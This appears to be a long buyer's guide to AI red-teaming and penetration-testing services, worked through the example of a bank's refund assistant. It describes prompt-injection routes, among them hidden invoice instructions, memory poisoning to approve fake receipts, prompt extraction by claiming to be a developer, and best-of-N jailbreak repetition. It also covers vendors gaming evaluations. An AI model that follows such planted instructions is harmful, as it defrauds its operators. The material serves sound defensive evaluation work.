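The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The research organisation RAND had earlier found no statistically significant benefit when people used AI for hacking tasks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND concluded that the AI of April 2026 made such skills much more widely available. A provider's claim about what machines cannot do therefore needs to name a model and give a recent date.

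People still have an advantage in deciding what to attack and why. The cloud security company Wiz reports in *AI Agents vs Humans* that agents solved fewer of its nine challenges when they had a whole domain to search instead of a single target, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between sites, while the human tester narrowed the search after finding something promising. Even so, each success with agents cost only $1 to $10, so a company could afford to let them search inefficiently.

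### Short or long effort

More attempts find more weaknesses, and the public contests show no sign of a limit. Dziemian and colleagues found that in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

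If every attempt on a given model had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would break the weakest model at least once 83% of the time and the strongest about 10% of the time. With 500 attempts, the figure for the strongest would be 92%. A short test can therefore expose a weak system, but it gives little evidence of how a strong one would hold up against a patient attacker. The calculation is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn, and a few skilled contestants disproportionately influenced the results.

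Contestants also had advantages that an outsider would lack, since they saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. A fraudster would first have to spend time learning how the bank's assistant works, and a short commercial test may leave out that stage.

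Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that in the company's original contest, which began in September 2024, participants broke the weakest models within minutes and the stronger ones usually within about a day. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports Fredrikson's view that models have become much more robust since then, and that attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that Gray Swan has repeated the indirect injection contest several times in 2026. The largest round, with $300,000 in prizes, opened in October.

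Hours alone are a poor measure of quality, however. On Dreadnode's site, the median time spent on a puzzle was 22 minutes for people who solved it and 42 minutes for people who failed. Lin and colleagues found no relationship between the professionals' active working time and their success. A skilled tester may therefore bill fewer hours than a struggling one.

The benefit of a longer test probably depends on how testers use the time. They can study the organisation, follow a weakness further, or wait for the defenders to react. Lin and colleagues note that their ten-hour limit was much shorter than the one or two weeks of a typical penetration test. None of these studies gave comparable human teams different amounts of time on the same target, so a buyer can't tell from them whether a fourth week is worth the price.

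### How professional testers use AI

Buyers of threat-led penetration testing already get a mixture of human and machine work. CREST, the accreditation body, surveyed 26 providers of such tests for a study. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarised it in November. Of those providers, 81% use AI beyond experimentation, most often for reporting and assessment, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. 65% expect AI to support at least 40% of their testing tasks within the next 12 months.

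None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question let AI test autonomously, and only one commercial provider does. This caution makes sense on a bank's live systems, especially since Yu and colleagues found that testers with AI went out of scope more often. But it also means that we can learn little from these providers about what unsupervised agents could achieve.

Among providers that use AI to imitate particular attackers, 86% say it has made the imitation more accurate and realistic, though they were judging their own work. The study also raises the possibility that AI may fall back on generic patterns and make different attackers look alike, which would defeat the purpose of adversary emulation. If an agent must wait for human approval at each step, the attack slows down, and the defenders' response may look better or worse than it would against a real intruder. CREST recommends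 that testers record such changes and consider how they affect the conclusions.

CREST also surveyed ordinary penetration testers. Its *AI in Penetration Testing* found that 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for vulnerability scanning. Simpson adds that 76% of providers had increased their use of AI in the past year, and 85% expected clients to demand more openness about it. A phrase such as "human-led" can describe almost any division of labour, so buyers have good reason to ask who or what chose the targets, ran the attacks and checked the findings.

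### The case for scanning

Deeper tests find weaknesses that scans miss, but many attackers never look for those weaknesses. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted hacking. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Criminals used AI to make these attacks, mostly on ordinary systems, so the finding does not show which attacks on AI systems are common. But when attackers can cheaply try every known weakness, it becomes more urgent to find and repair those weaknesses first.

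Nasr and colleagues similarly note that the filters they defeated can still stop unskilled or opportunistic attackers and are easy to install. If the bank's losses come mainly from customers who copy a trick from a forum, a scan that includes the trick may prevent more losses than a month of original research.

Breadth matters too, since a deep test follows only a few paths. Kaplan, in *The next evolution of the penetration test must include agentic AI*, cites industry research in which companies tested only 32% of the systems an attacker could reach. Kaplan runs Synack, which sells testing, so the figure helps his argument, but few companies could afford to have people test everything they own. In Lin and colleagues' study, most flaws were each found by only one or two of the ten professionals. On a network of 8,000 computers, a second tester may mostly find different flaws, and a cheap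 tool that checks every machine covers some of what both would miss.

AI systems also change faster than people can retest them. If the bank adjusts its assistant every week, parts of the report on a six-week emulation will describe versions that are no longer in use, while a scan can test the current one.

A scan's value depends on where its attacks come from. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, written by researchers who helped to analyse Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but that the reverse was not true. A provider that collects attacks developed against weak models could therefore have a huge library that rarely works on a robust one. The buyer should ask when the provider last added attacks and which models those attacks had beaten.

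### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared what several commercial AI red-team services find in the same AI system. The available research compares attack methods, contest entrants, practice-site users and agents that researchers built or configured themselves. It supports the claim that adaptive testing finds more than static testing, but it does not show that a particular $100,000 engagement finds more than a particular $5,000 scan.

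Research on AI-enabled testing has similar gaps. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, found that only 12% of the assessments it examined compared agents with humans. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the testing company Ethiack, argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* that current benchmarks use narrow tasks with preset goals and so give little guidance about which agent will do best on real targets. They propose scoring agents on all the weaknesses in a realistic system, over repeated runs. The same design would suit a comparison of commercial services, but someone would have to pay for it, and vendors that expect to do badly have little reason to take part.

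### Which test suits which decision

Even without that comparison, a buyer can choose a test based on the decision its result will inform. The recommendations below follow from the evidence above and from what each kind of test examines.

| Decision | Suitable test | What to insist on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a routine update | AI scan | The same saved attacks as last time, plus some recent ones |
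| Which model or filter to buy | Adaptive testing of each option inside the application | Equal effort against each, and a check on legitimate requests |
| Whether to let the assistant pay refunds or read outside documents | Penetration test of the whole AI system | Attacks through every route an outsider controls, with effects checked in the records |
| Whether staff would notice and stop a fraud | Red team on the live service | Defenders who do not know about the test |
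| Whether defences hold against an attacker the company has reason to fear | Adversary emulation | Evidence about that attacker, and enough time to follow a weakness to its end |
| Whether a repair works | Adaptive retest | New variants of the attack as well as the original |
| Whether a chatbot with no private data or tools is fit to publish | AI scan with checked results | A person who reads the failures |

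People or agents could carry out most of these tests. For the refund decision, the bank might reasonably prefer a strong agent that tries hundreds of variations over a consultant who tries 20, as long as a person sets the goal, enforces the scope and confirms the findings. When testing its fraud staff, the bank would want people in control throughout, because a mistake could affect real customers.

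If the bank buys the scan first and fixes what it finds, the more expensive testers don't spend their first week rediscovering known problems. Fixing problems first doesn't suit a test of how well the defenders respond with the system as it stands, because repairs made just beforehand would change the result.

Sometimes the bank can make the decision without buying a test. Adaptive attackers have beaten so many defences that it is safer to assume someone will eventually fool the assistant. Capping automatic refunds at $50 a claim and $500 a day across all customers limits the loss whether or not the model resists. Testers then need to check only whether anyone can get round the cap, which is a narrower question than whether anyone can fool the model and costs much less to answer.

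## How to choose and check a provider

A bank that asks five companies for "an AI red team" may get five quotes for different kinds of work, and the cheapest will probably be for a scan. The bank can compare the quotes fairly only if it first decides what it wants to find out and sends every company the same description of the work.

### The decision and the threat model

Suppose the bank's assistant pays refunds of up to $50 without human approval, and the bank wants to raise that limit to $200. Before the test, the bank should write down which results would change its mind. For example, it might raise the limit only if every way the testers find to trigger a false payment is fixed and each fix passes a retest. Without such a rule, a manager who wants the higher limit can explain away almost any finding.

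The bank then writes a threat model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives examples under six headings in its account of designing AI red-teaming exercises. The bank's version could look like this.

| Heading | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| AI system | Support assistant that reads messages and uploaded files |
| Privileges | Searches internal documents and pays refunds of up to $200 |
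| People involved | Fraudsters with a few genuine accounts and no accomplice inside the bank |
| Vulnerability | The assistant pays on false evidence or follows a planted instruction |
| Consequences | Lost money, and delays for honest customers if the bank freezes refunds |
| Possible defence | Check each claim against the shop's records; cap total refunds per day |

These headings leave out the attackers' budget. The bank should add a figure for it, because the budget affects how long the testers need to keep trying.

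A red team's threat model and tools both limit what it can find. CSET compares this to hiring people to break into a vault. A company worried about burglars would give them lockpicks and rope, while one worried about someone talking their way in would give them personnel files. Lockpicks could spoil the second test, since an employee who noticed them would become suspicious.

CSET examined 23 resources for AI red teaming, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. Some came with ready-made inputs, which makes them quick to run but fixes the threat model in advance. CSET puts garak in this group, although garak now includes some adaptive attacks. Others, such as UK AISI's Inspect, let testers build almost any test, but they must supply the data and write code. A team without programmers is therefore limited to the threats the toolmakers anticipated, even when it uses a flexible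 tool.

More than half of the tools used AI to judge the replies, and none had a built-in way for people to score them. CSET found no discussion of the AI judges' reliability in the documentation, although garak's documentation now includes some accuracy figures.

If a provider's only tool sends text to a chat window, the bank's test leaves out forged receipts even though no one decided to exclude them. The bank can prevent this by asking the provider which tool or person would test each entry in the bank's threat model.

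### Boundary and access

The boundary is a list of the parts testers may attack. For the refund decision, it has to include the chat, the upload page, the document search, the refund tool and the notes the assistant writes for staff. The bank should also list what it leaves out and why, so that nobody later assumes the untested parts are sound.

The OWASP AI Exchange treats conventional penetration testing, validation of the model's performance and AI security testing as three separate strategies. A provider that offers only AI security testing may never examine the software that opens uploaded files, so the bank has to order that work separately, from the same provider or another.

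To save time, the bank could give testers its internal refund policy on the first day, as long as the report records this advantage. Read-only access to the payment records gives them no such advantage, because it only shows whether an attack worked. The bank can use a test copy of the assistant with play money, since it wants to know whether the assistant pays false claims, not whether staff notice. The copy needs the same model, instructions and tools as the live service.

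### OWASP's criteria for providers

In early 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide to help buyers distinguish meaningful testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" services.

The guide sets different criteria for simple and advanced systems. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* lists customer chatbots, internal assistants and programs that answer questions from company documents among the simple systems. A provider should be able to test these with long conversations, assumed identities and attacks on document retrieval, and should repeat its attempts.

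Advanced systems may call tools, keep memories or divide a task among several agents. For these systems, OWASP expects a provider to test whether an attacker can alter a request to a tool, plant an instruction in memory, or get an ordinary user's agent to use an administrator's tool. OWASP also expects the provider to be able to follow an attack from one session into another.

The bank's assistant is hard to place in this split because it looks like an ordinary customer chatbot but can pay out money. The German testing firm usd raises the same problem in its *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), noting that even a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. A buyer can avoid the problem by classifying a system by the most damaging thing it can do, which puts the bank's assistant among the advanced systems.

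OWASP's warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that check only what the model writes. Strong providers can reproduce their multi-turn attacks, find problems specific to the customer, have people verify serious findings, and explain what each failure would mean for the business.

OWASP also wants measurements that a buyer can understand and reproduce. For a simple system, these include how often jailbreaks succeed, attacks get past the filters and the model makes things up, and how serious any leaks are. For an advanced system, they include the rate of unsafe tool calls and how often one agent contaminates another. OWASP warns against severity scores when the provider doesn't explain how it calculated them.

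A buyer should expect specific answers about how long the provider keeps prompts and replies, who can read them, how it separates them from other clients' data and whether it passes them to another company's model. If the provider uses an outside language model to judge whether attacks succeed, and an attack extracts a customer's address, the company that runs that model also receives the address. For sensitive systems, OWASP suggests tools that run on the buyer's own computers.

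usd has two further complaints. It thinks the guide pays too much attention to automated tools and too little to the websites, databases and permissions around the model. The second complaint is sound, given how often serious attacks have combined a model's weakness with an ordinary software flaw. The first is harder to accept as usd states it, since recent agents have devised attacks that earlier tools could not, and usd sells the expert work that it recommends. usd also notes that German-speaking buyers would call most of the services in the guide penetration tests, not red teaming. A provider could therefore meet every criterion without ever imitating a particular attacker.

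### What a provider can satisfy on paper

Providers can read the guide too, and they can use a language model to write convincing answers to any questionnaire based on it. The first column below lists signs and demands from the guide, as reported by Help Net Security. The other columns suggest how a weak provider might appear to meet them and what a buyer could request instead.

| OWASP looks for | A weak provider could offer | Better evidence |
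|---|---|---|
| Reproducible multi-turn attacks | A polished transcript from an old job | A live demonstration on a system the buyer chooses |
| Novel findings from custom tests | One impressive finding by someone who has since left | Findings from a short trial on the buyer's test copy |
| Human checks of serious findings | A statement that experts review everything | Reviewers' notes, including findings they rejected |
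| Tests of tools and memory | A brochure that lists both | A log in which a planted memory leads to a tool call |
| Transparent metrics | A formula for an overall score | Raw counts from which the buyer can recalculate the score |
| Clear data handling | A privacy policy | A contract clause with a deletion date and a right to audit |

A provider's answers about data handling are the easiest to enforce, because the buyer can write them into the contract. A questionnaire can't show whether the testers are good at finding new attacks, so the buyer has to watch them work or test them on a system with known flaws.

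The same caution applies to methods. OWASP has since published a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* with an eight-phase procedure. The bank can ask which phases a quoted price covers and who does each one, but a provider could complete all eight and still learn little from any of them.

### Two proposals for the bank's assistant

The bank sends its decision, threat model, boundary and access terms to several companies. It asks each to break down its price by activity, name the staff and describe the first attacks they would try. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of case studies and research, includes the questions of what counts as success and which version of a model the testers examined. The bank should require answers to both in the proposal as well as the report.

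Two of the replies, both invented, look like this.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Advanced AI red team | Penetration test of the refund assistant |
| Price | $24,000 | $60,000 |
| Duration | Two weeks | Five weeks |
| Person-days | 4: setup 1, review 2, report 1 | 40: planning 4, attack 24, checking and report 5, joint review 3, retest 4 |
| Access | Chat interface and the assistant's instructions | Three customer accounts, the refund policy and read-only payment records |
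| Tools and routes in scope | Chat only | Chat, upload page, document search, refund tool and staff notes |
| Staff | "Certified AI security experts" | Two named testers, for 25 and 15 days |
| Novel work | "Proprietary library of 15,000 attacks, updated weekly" | Attacks designed around the refund rules, with three initial ideas |
| Retest | Free rerun of the same attacks within 90 days | New variants of each attack after the repair |

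Provider A would charge the bank $6,000 for each day of staff time, compared with Provider B's $1,500, although A's total price looks low. Part of A's fee pays for software, which is reasonable, but A doesn't indicate how much in its proposal.

Two days of review is also too short for A's 15,000 attacks. If its judge flagged 4% of them, someone would have 600 conversations to check. At five minutes each, that would take 50 hours, and two working days provide 16. A would have to skip about two-thirds of the flagged conversations or group them by a method it should explain.

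The bank can't judge A by person-days alone, because an AI agent can now do much of a tester's work. If A says its software adapts its attacks and needs little supervision, the bank should ask for the log of a sample session to see whether the software uses what it learns from one reply in its next attempt and tries another route when it gets stuck. A's limited scope counts against it more than its small staff does, because even an excellent agent with the access A requests could not test a forged receipt or find out whether the refund tool paid.

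The lines on novel work and retesting also suggest a scan. A offers a library it had before the bank contacted it, and a rerun would show only whether the repair stops attacks the bank has already seen. The staff line is the weakest evidence, since a company can name a well-known expert who then spends an hour on the job. The bank also cannot learn from company accreditation, such as CREST's, who will do the work. B's promise of 25 and 15 days is useful only if the contract requires the bank's consent before B replaces either tester.

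B's proposal describes a penetration test, and B calls it one. To turn it into adversary emulation, B would need to add time to research real refund fraudsters and trace each attack to evidence about them. If the bank also wanted to know whether its analysts would notice the attacks, B would have to run the test on the live service. The bank can reasonably decide on the refund limit without these extras.

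Before choosing, the bank should ask each provider whether it or its owner also sells models or filters, and what it would leave untested. A provider that answers "nothing" to the second question probably hasn't thought about it.

### Planting weaknesses

A planted weakness is a flaw the buyer puts in a test system to see whether the tester finds it. The bank can make a separate copy of the assistant, plant a dozen flaws in it, and pay both providers for a one-week trial. It gives both the same access, since otherwise A might miss flaws only because it could not reach them.

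Six of the flaws follow patterns available in a public collection. For instance, the assistant follows instructions hidden in an invoice as white text, or reveals its own instructions when a customer claims to be a developer. The other six take several steps to exploit. In one, a customer gets the assistant to save a note that a shop is "verified", and in a later conversation the refund tool accepts receipts from that shop without checking them. In another, a refused claim goes to the support desk with the customer's own explanation in the field for the assistant's findings.

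Reliable flaws are easier to plant in memory, permissions and tools than in the model, whose answers vary. One of the bank's engineers should carry out each attack at least ten times before the trial and record how often it works. If an attack works only one time in ten, a tester who has the right idea and tries it three times will fail 73% of the time, so the bank shouldn't count that failure as lack of skill.

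Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Known-pattern flaws found, out of 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Multi-step flaws found, out of 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Total, out of 12 | 6 | 9 |

The rows show that A provides a different service from B, although the totals make it look only slightly weaker. A found known patterns at least as well as B did, but it found nothing else. If the bank wanted a cheap check after each update, it might sensibly choose A.

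Six flaws are too few to measure either provider's detection rate precisely. If A had a 39% chance of finding each multi-step flaw, it would miss all six about one time in 20, since 0.61⁶ is roughly 0.05. Using one-sided 95% bounds, A's zero out of six is therefore compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 39%, and B's four out of six is compatible with a rate as low as 27%.

Those ranges overlap, but the bank can compare the two providers more directly because both looked for the same flaws. B found four multi-step flaws that A missed, while A found no multi-step flaws that B missed. If the two were equally good, all four would go to B about one time in 16, as often as a coin lands heads four times in a row. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that B is better at finding such flaws. A found one known-pattern flaw that B missed, but a single flaw is almost no evidence of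 which provider is better at finding that kind.

The bank would need to plant 29 multi-step flaws to bring the upper limit below 10% for a provider that finds none of them. Few buyers could build that many. A trade body or a group of banks could share the cost of a common test system, but would have to replace the flaws regularly as providers learned them.

A smaller buyer might plant three flaws in the system it wants tested. A provider that misses all three could still have a true detection rate of up to 63%, so the buyer should ask for an explanation before drawing conclusions. Looking for these flaws also takes time that testers could spend on real ones. The buyer must keep the planted flaws out of the live service and remove them from the test copy before using it for anything else.

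The trial measures only the ability to find flaws that the bank's engineers could imagine, but an attacker may find a route that nobody planted. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that UK AISI had hardened and in which it had planted no attack path. The bank should therefore record any real flaw that A or B finds during the trial, since finding one may be better evidence of skill than finding several planted flaws.

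### Estimating what both testers missed

A buyer that hires two testers can estimate how much they missed without having to prepare planted flaws. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, return them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one tester finds 10 flaws in the bank's assistant and another, working separately, finds 8. Four flaws appear on both lists, so the second tester found 40% of the flaws the first one did. If the second tester also found 40% of all the flaws, then 8 is 40% of the total, and the total is 20. In general, the estimated total is the first count times the second, divided by the number of flaws on both lists, which here is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. The testers found 14 different flaws between them, so about six remain unfound.

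The estimate is usually too low because some flaws are easier to find than others, and both testers find the easy ones. For example, a system might have 10 easy flaws, each of which either tester has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each tester would find 10 flaws, and the two would have between six and seven in common. The formula would then give a total of about 15, half the true total of 30.

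The planted trial shows the same bias. A found 6 flaws, B found 9, and they shared 5, which gives an estimate of about 11. The bank knows there were 12. The estimate is close only because B found most of the hard flaws. If both providers had been like A, the formula would have given a total of six.

Two testers who use the same AI assistant may produce an even worse estimate, because the similar paths that Yu and colleagues observed would increase the overlap. The opposite error occurs if the testers divide the work. If one tests the chat and the other the upload page, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula then gives no answer.

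Small counts also make the estimate unstable. With three shared flaws instead of four, the estimate in the first example would rise from 20 to about 27, and with five it would fall to 16. The bank also needs a rule for when two findings count as the same flaw, because a tester who lists 12 versions of one attack as 12 findings would distort every number in the formula. If the estimate suggests that many flaws remain, more testing is probably worthwhile, but a low estimate doesn't prove that the testers found nearly everything.

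### When participants prepare for the test

If a provider can prepare for a trial, the trial may measure how well it prepared. Security product vendors have shown how this happens in MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations. The roles in the bank's trial are reversed there, with MITRE's staff attacking a simulated network and the vendors using their products to try to detect or stop the attack.

Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test". MITRE announces the threat beforehand, and vendors can adjust their products during the test. In 2024, MITRE added harmless background activity to make the test more realistic. To suit the scoring, some vendors responded by setting their products to raise alerts for all kinds of harmless activity, which would have given a real security team far too many alerts to handle.

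Around 30 vendors took part in 2022 and 2023, but only 19 did in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Techzine reports that about two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack steps in 2024, while the average in 2025 was close to 100%. Scores rose partly because weaker participants had left. That can raise the average even if no product improves, and a buyer who sees only the published results would not know those vendors had left.

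Three strong vendors, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, also withdrew from the 2025 MITRE evaluations. All three said they wanted to concentrate on their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). CrowdStrike took part that year, although Igal Gofman, a director of engineering there, called the evaluations "vendor theater" that companies entered for publicity.

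MITRE has a reasonable reply to part of this criticism. Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that the programme does not rank vendors and exists partly to help them improve their products, and advance notice serves that purpose. Lex Crumpton of MITRE told Dark Reading, in *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*, that vendors receive a list of possible techniques but not MITRE's selection from it. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted some of the blame for the withdrawals. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the test may have become too hard and that MITRE had let its annual forum with vendors lapse.

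MITRE has also made its evaluations harder to game. The 2025 round included a test of only harmless activity, so any blocked action was a mistake. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* names Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos as the vendors that blocked something. For 2026, the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) promised a single scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results".

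In September 2026, the British testing company SE Labs announced PIVOT, a rival to MITRE's evaluations. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) lists Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the participants. Companies can enter both programmes. CrowdStrike and Sophos took part in MITRE's 2025 round, and Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn from MITRE's programme a year before SE Labs announced PIVOT. The trade article *SE Labs leads UK cybersecurity testing shift* therefore overstates the change when it describes "a wave" of companies that have abandoned MITRE's test. MITRE's evaluations continue, and Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part this year.

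PIVOT follows each attack from beginning to end and records how far the attacker got, so a product earns less credit for an alert that prevented no damage. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester can examine the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results, which it expects to do in January 2027. But PIVOT has some of the same weaknesses. Vendors choose whether to enter, and SE Labs refined the public test using feedback from several vendors in a private pilot. It is too early to call PIVOT harder to game because no one has seen how its scores compare with customers' experience.

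The bank's providers could use similar tactics, such as reporting every oddity as a serious finding so that the list is bound to include the planted flaws. To discourage this, the bank can include a few features that look dangerous but are safe, and deduct points for each one reported as a flaw. One example is a refund tool that accepts a false claim at first but rejects it before payment. The bank should also keep the list of planted flaws secret and use new flaws for each trial.

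A provider could also send its best people to the trial and others to the paid work. The bank can name the trial team's members in the contract, then add one or two new flaws to the test copy during that work to see whether the team still finds them.

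## How to read the results

The most prominent number in the provider's report to the bank is usually an attack success rate. A rate of 4% means that the provider sent a particular set of attacks to one version of the assistant, and one judge flagged 4% of the replies. It would equal the next fraudster's chance of success only if fraudsters used the same attacks in the same proportions and gave up after one try.

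### When two rates are comparable

Providers use success rates to rank models and to show that a filter works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for such comparisons. Both rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. To illustrate the first condition, they note that nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part.

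Published research on jailbreaks contains similar mismatches. One study reported that its method succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method. But the rival got one reply per harmful request, while the new method got 392, from eight tries under each of 49 settings, and software picked the most promising reply for the judge. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries could explain much of the gap.

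Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sent each of 160 requests from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times, unaltered, at a setting that makes replies more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, a provider that advertises sophisticated attacks should be able to show that they succeed more often than sending the same request 50 times.

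A test can also measure the wrong thing. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten concerned political activities, a category where the original study had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues compared those ten with OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two.

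A judge can make one system look safer than another even when it is equally accurate on both. Suppose half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each correctly. On the first system, it flags 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it flags 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, which gives a measured rate of 60%.

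*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight judges on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. The judges' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older model more vulnerable, by 4.4% to 1.9%, and another rated it less vulnerable, by 3.5% to 7.7%. A researcher who labelled every reply by hand found little difference, 4.2% against 5.0%. Some judges made plain mistakes, such as flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others defined success differently. One counted anything short of a refusal, and another looked for the exact behaviour requested. On a five-point scale, counting only the top score instead of three and above cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

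Some comparisons are still useful despite these problems. All eight judges rated a second, much stronger attack as far more successful than the first. A large gap under identical conditions probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of a few points may come from the judge.

A success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which software made 200 attempts to plant instructions in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 33%. A seller could accurately quote whichever figure suited it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* says that OpenAI instead published a robustness score for GPT-5.5, on which higher is better. A bank comparing two models should have one provider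 test both inside the assistant, with the same attacks, number of tries and judge. A person should also check a sample of the verdicts on each model.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The scan of the bank's assistant made 1,000 attempts, of which the judge flagged 40. Suppose the provider has checked the judge against replies that people labelled. It catches 90% of real successes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 3% of failures (its false-positive rate). If the true success rate is *t*, the flagged share should be

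0.04 = 0.90*t* + 0.03(1 − *t*)

and therefore

*t* = (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 1.1%.

In other words, about 11 or 12 attempts really worked. The judge caught ten of them and raised about 30 false alarms.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical testing in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a margin of error that reflects how many labelled replies the provider used. The bank should ask for that margin because the corrected rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate were 2% instead of 3%, the corrected rate would be 2.3%, and if it were 4%, the corrected rate would be zero.

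If the provider's 3% came from six mistakes in 200 harmless replies, the real false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 6%. The corrected success rate could then be above 3%, or it could be negative, which means only that the data can't rule out zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports three negative corrected rates for a film catalogue, where the judge's errors were estimated from three labelled items. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula also becomes less stable as the judge gets weaker.

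With only 40 flags, the bank can have someone read them all. The correction is more useful when a scan raises thousands. In a comparison of two systems, each needs its own error rates, and their margins of error add up. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a difference corrected this way could lie anywhere between −15 and +20 percentage points, too wide a range to show which side was ahead.

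### What a clean run shows

If the report lists no successes in 1,000 attempts, the bank should first ask how the provider arrived at zero. A judge with a 3% false-positive rate would flag about 30 harmless replies, so a run with no flags may mean that the judge failed or the attacks never reached the system. The provider may also have rounded. Four successes in 1,000 become 0% in a report that uses whole percentages. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that 0% reported without the number of attempts and the rounding rule does not establish that nothing happened.

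If people have checked the replies and the payment records and found no successes, the bank can calculate an upper limit on the success rate. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, all 1,000 fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 0.3%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts is a quick way to get the same answer.

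The limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the set.

A rate of 0.3% isn't necessarily low either, because an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which gives the following.

| True rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6% | 26% | 78% |
| 1.1% | 20% | 67% | More than 99% |
| 3% | 46% | 95% | More than 99% |

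So even if all 1,000 test attempts fail, the assistant could still be weak enough that a patient fraudster would probably beat it within 500. Whether anyone gets 500 tries depends on the bank. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom get that many, since each attempt adds to the risk of detection. If the bank locks an account after 20 suspicious messages, the first column applies, or one further right if the fraudster has several accounts.

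The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true of one attack repeated many times. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, planted instructions got an AI agent to carry out five harmful tasks 57% of the time on average. With 25 tries at each task, the average rose to 80%. If each task had had a 57% chance on every try, the average would have risen to almost 100%. Some tasks nearly always worked and others nearly always failed, so repetition helped less than the 57% average suggests.

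Repetition can also change which attack is more dangerous. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few tries at each request to estimate how the chance of success varies between requests, then projects the result of many tries. Some attacks that did worse than others on the first try overtook them as the number of tries increased.

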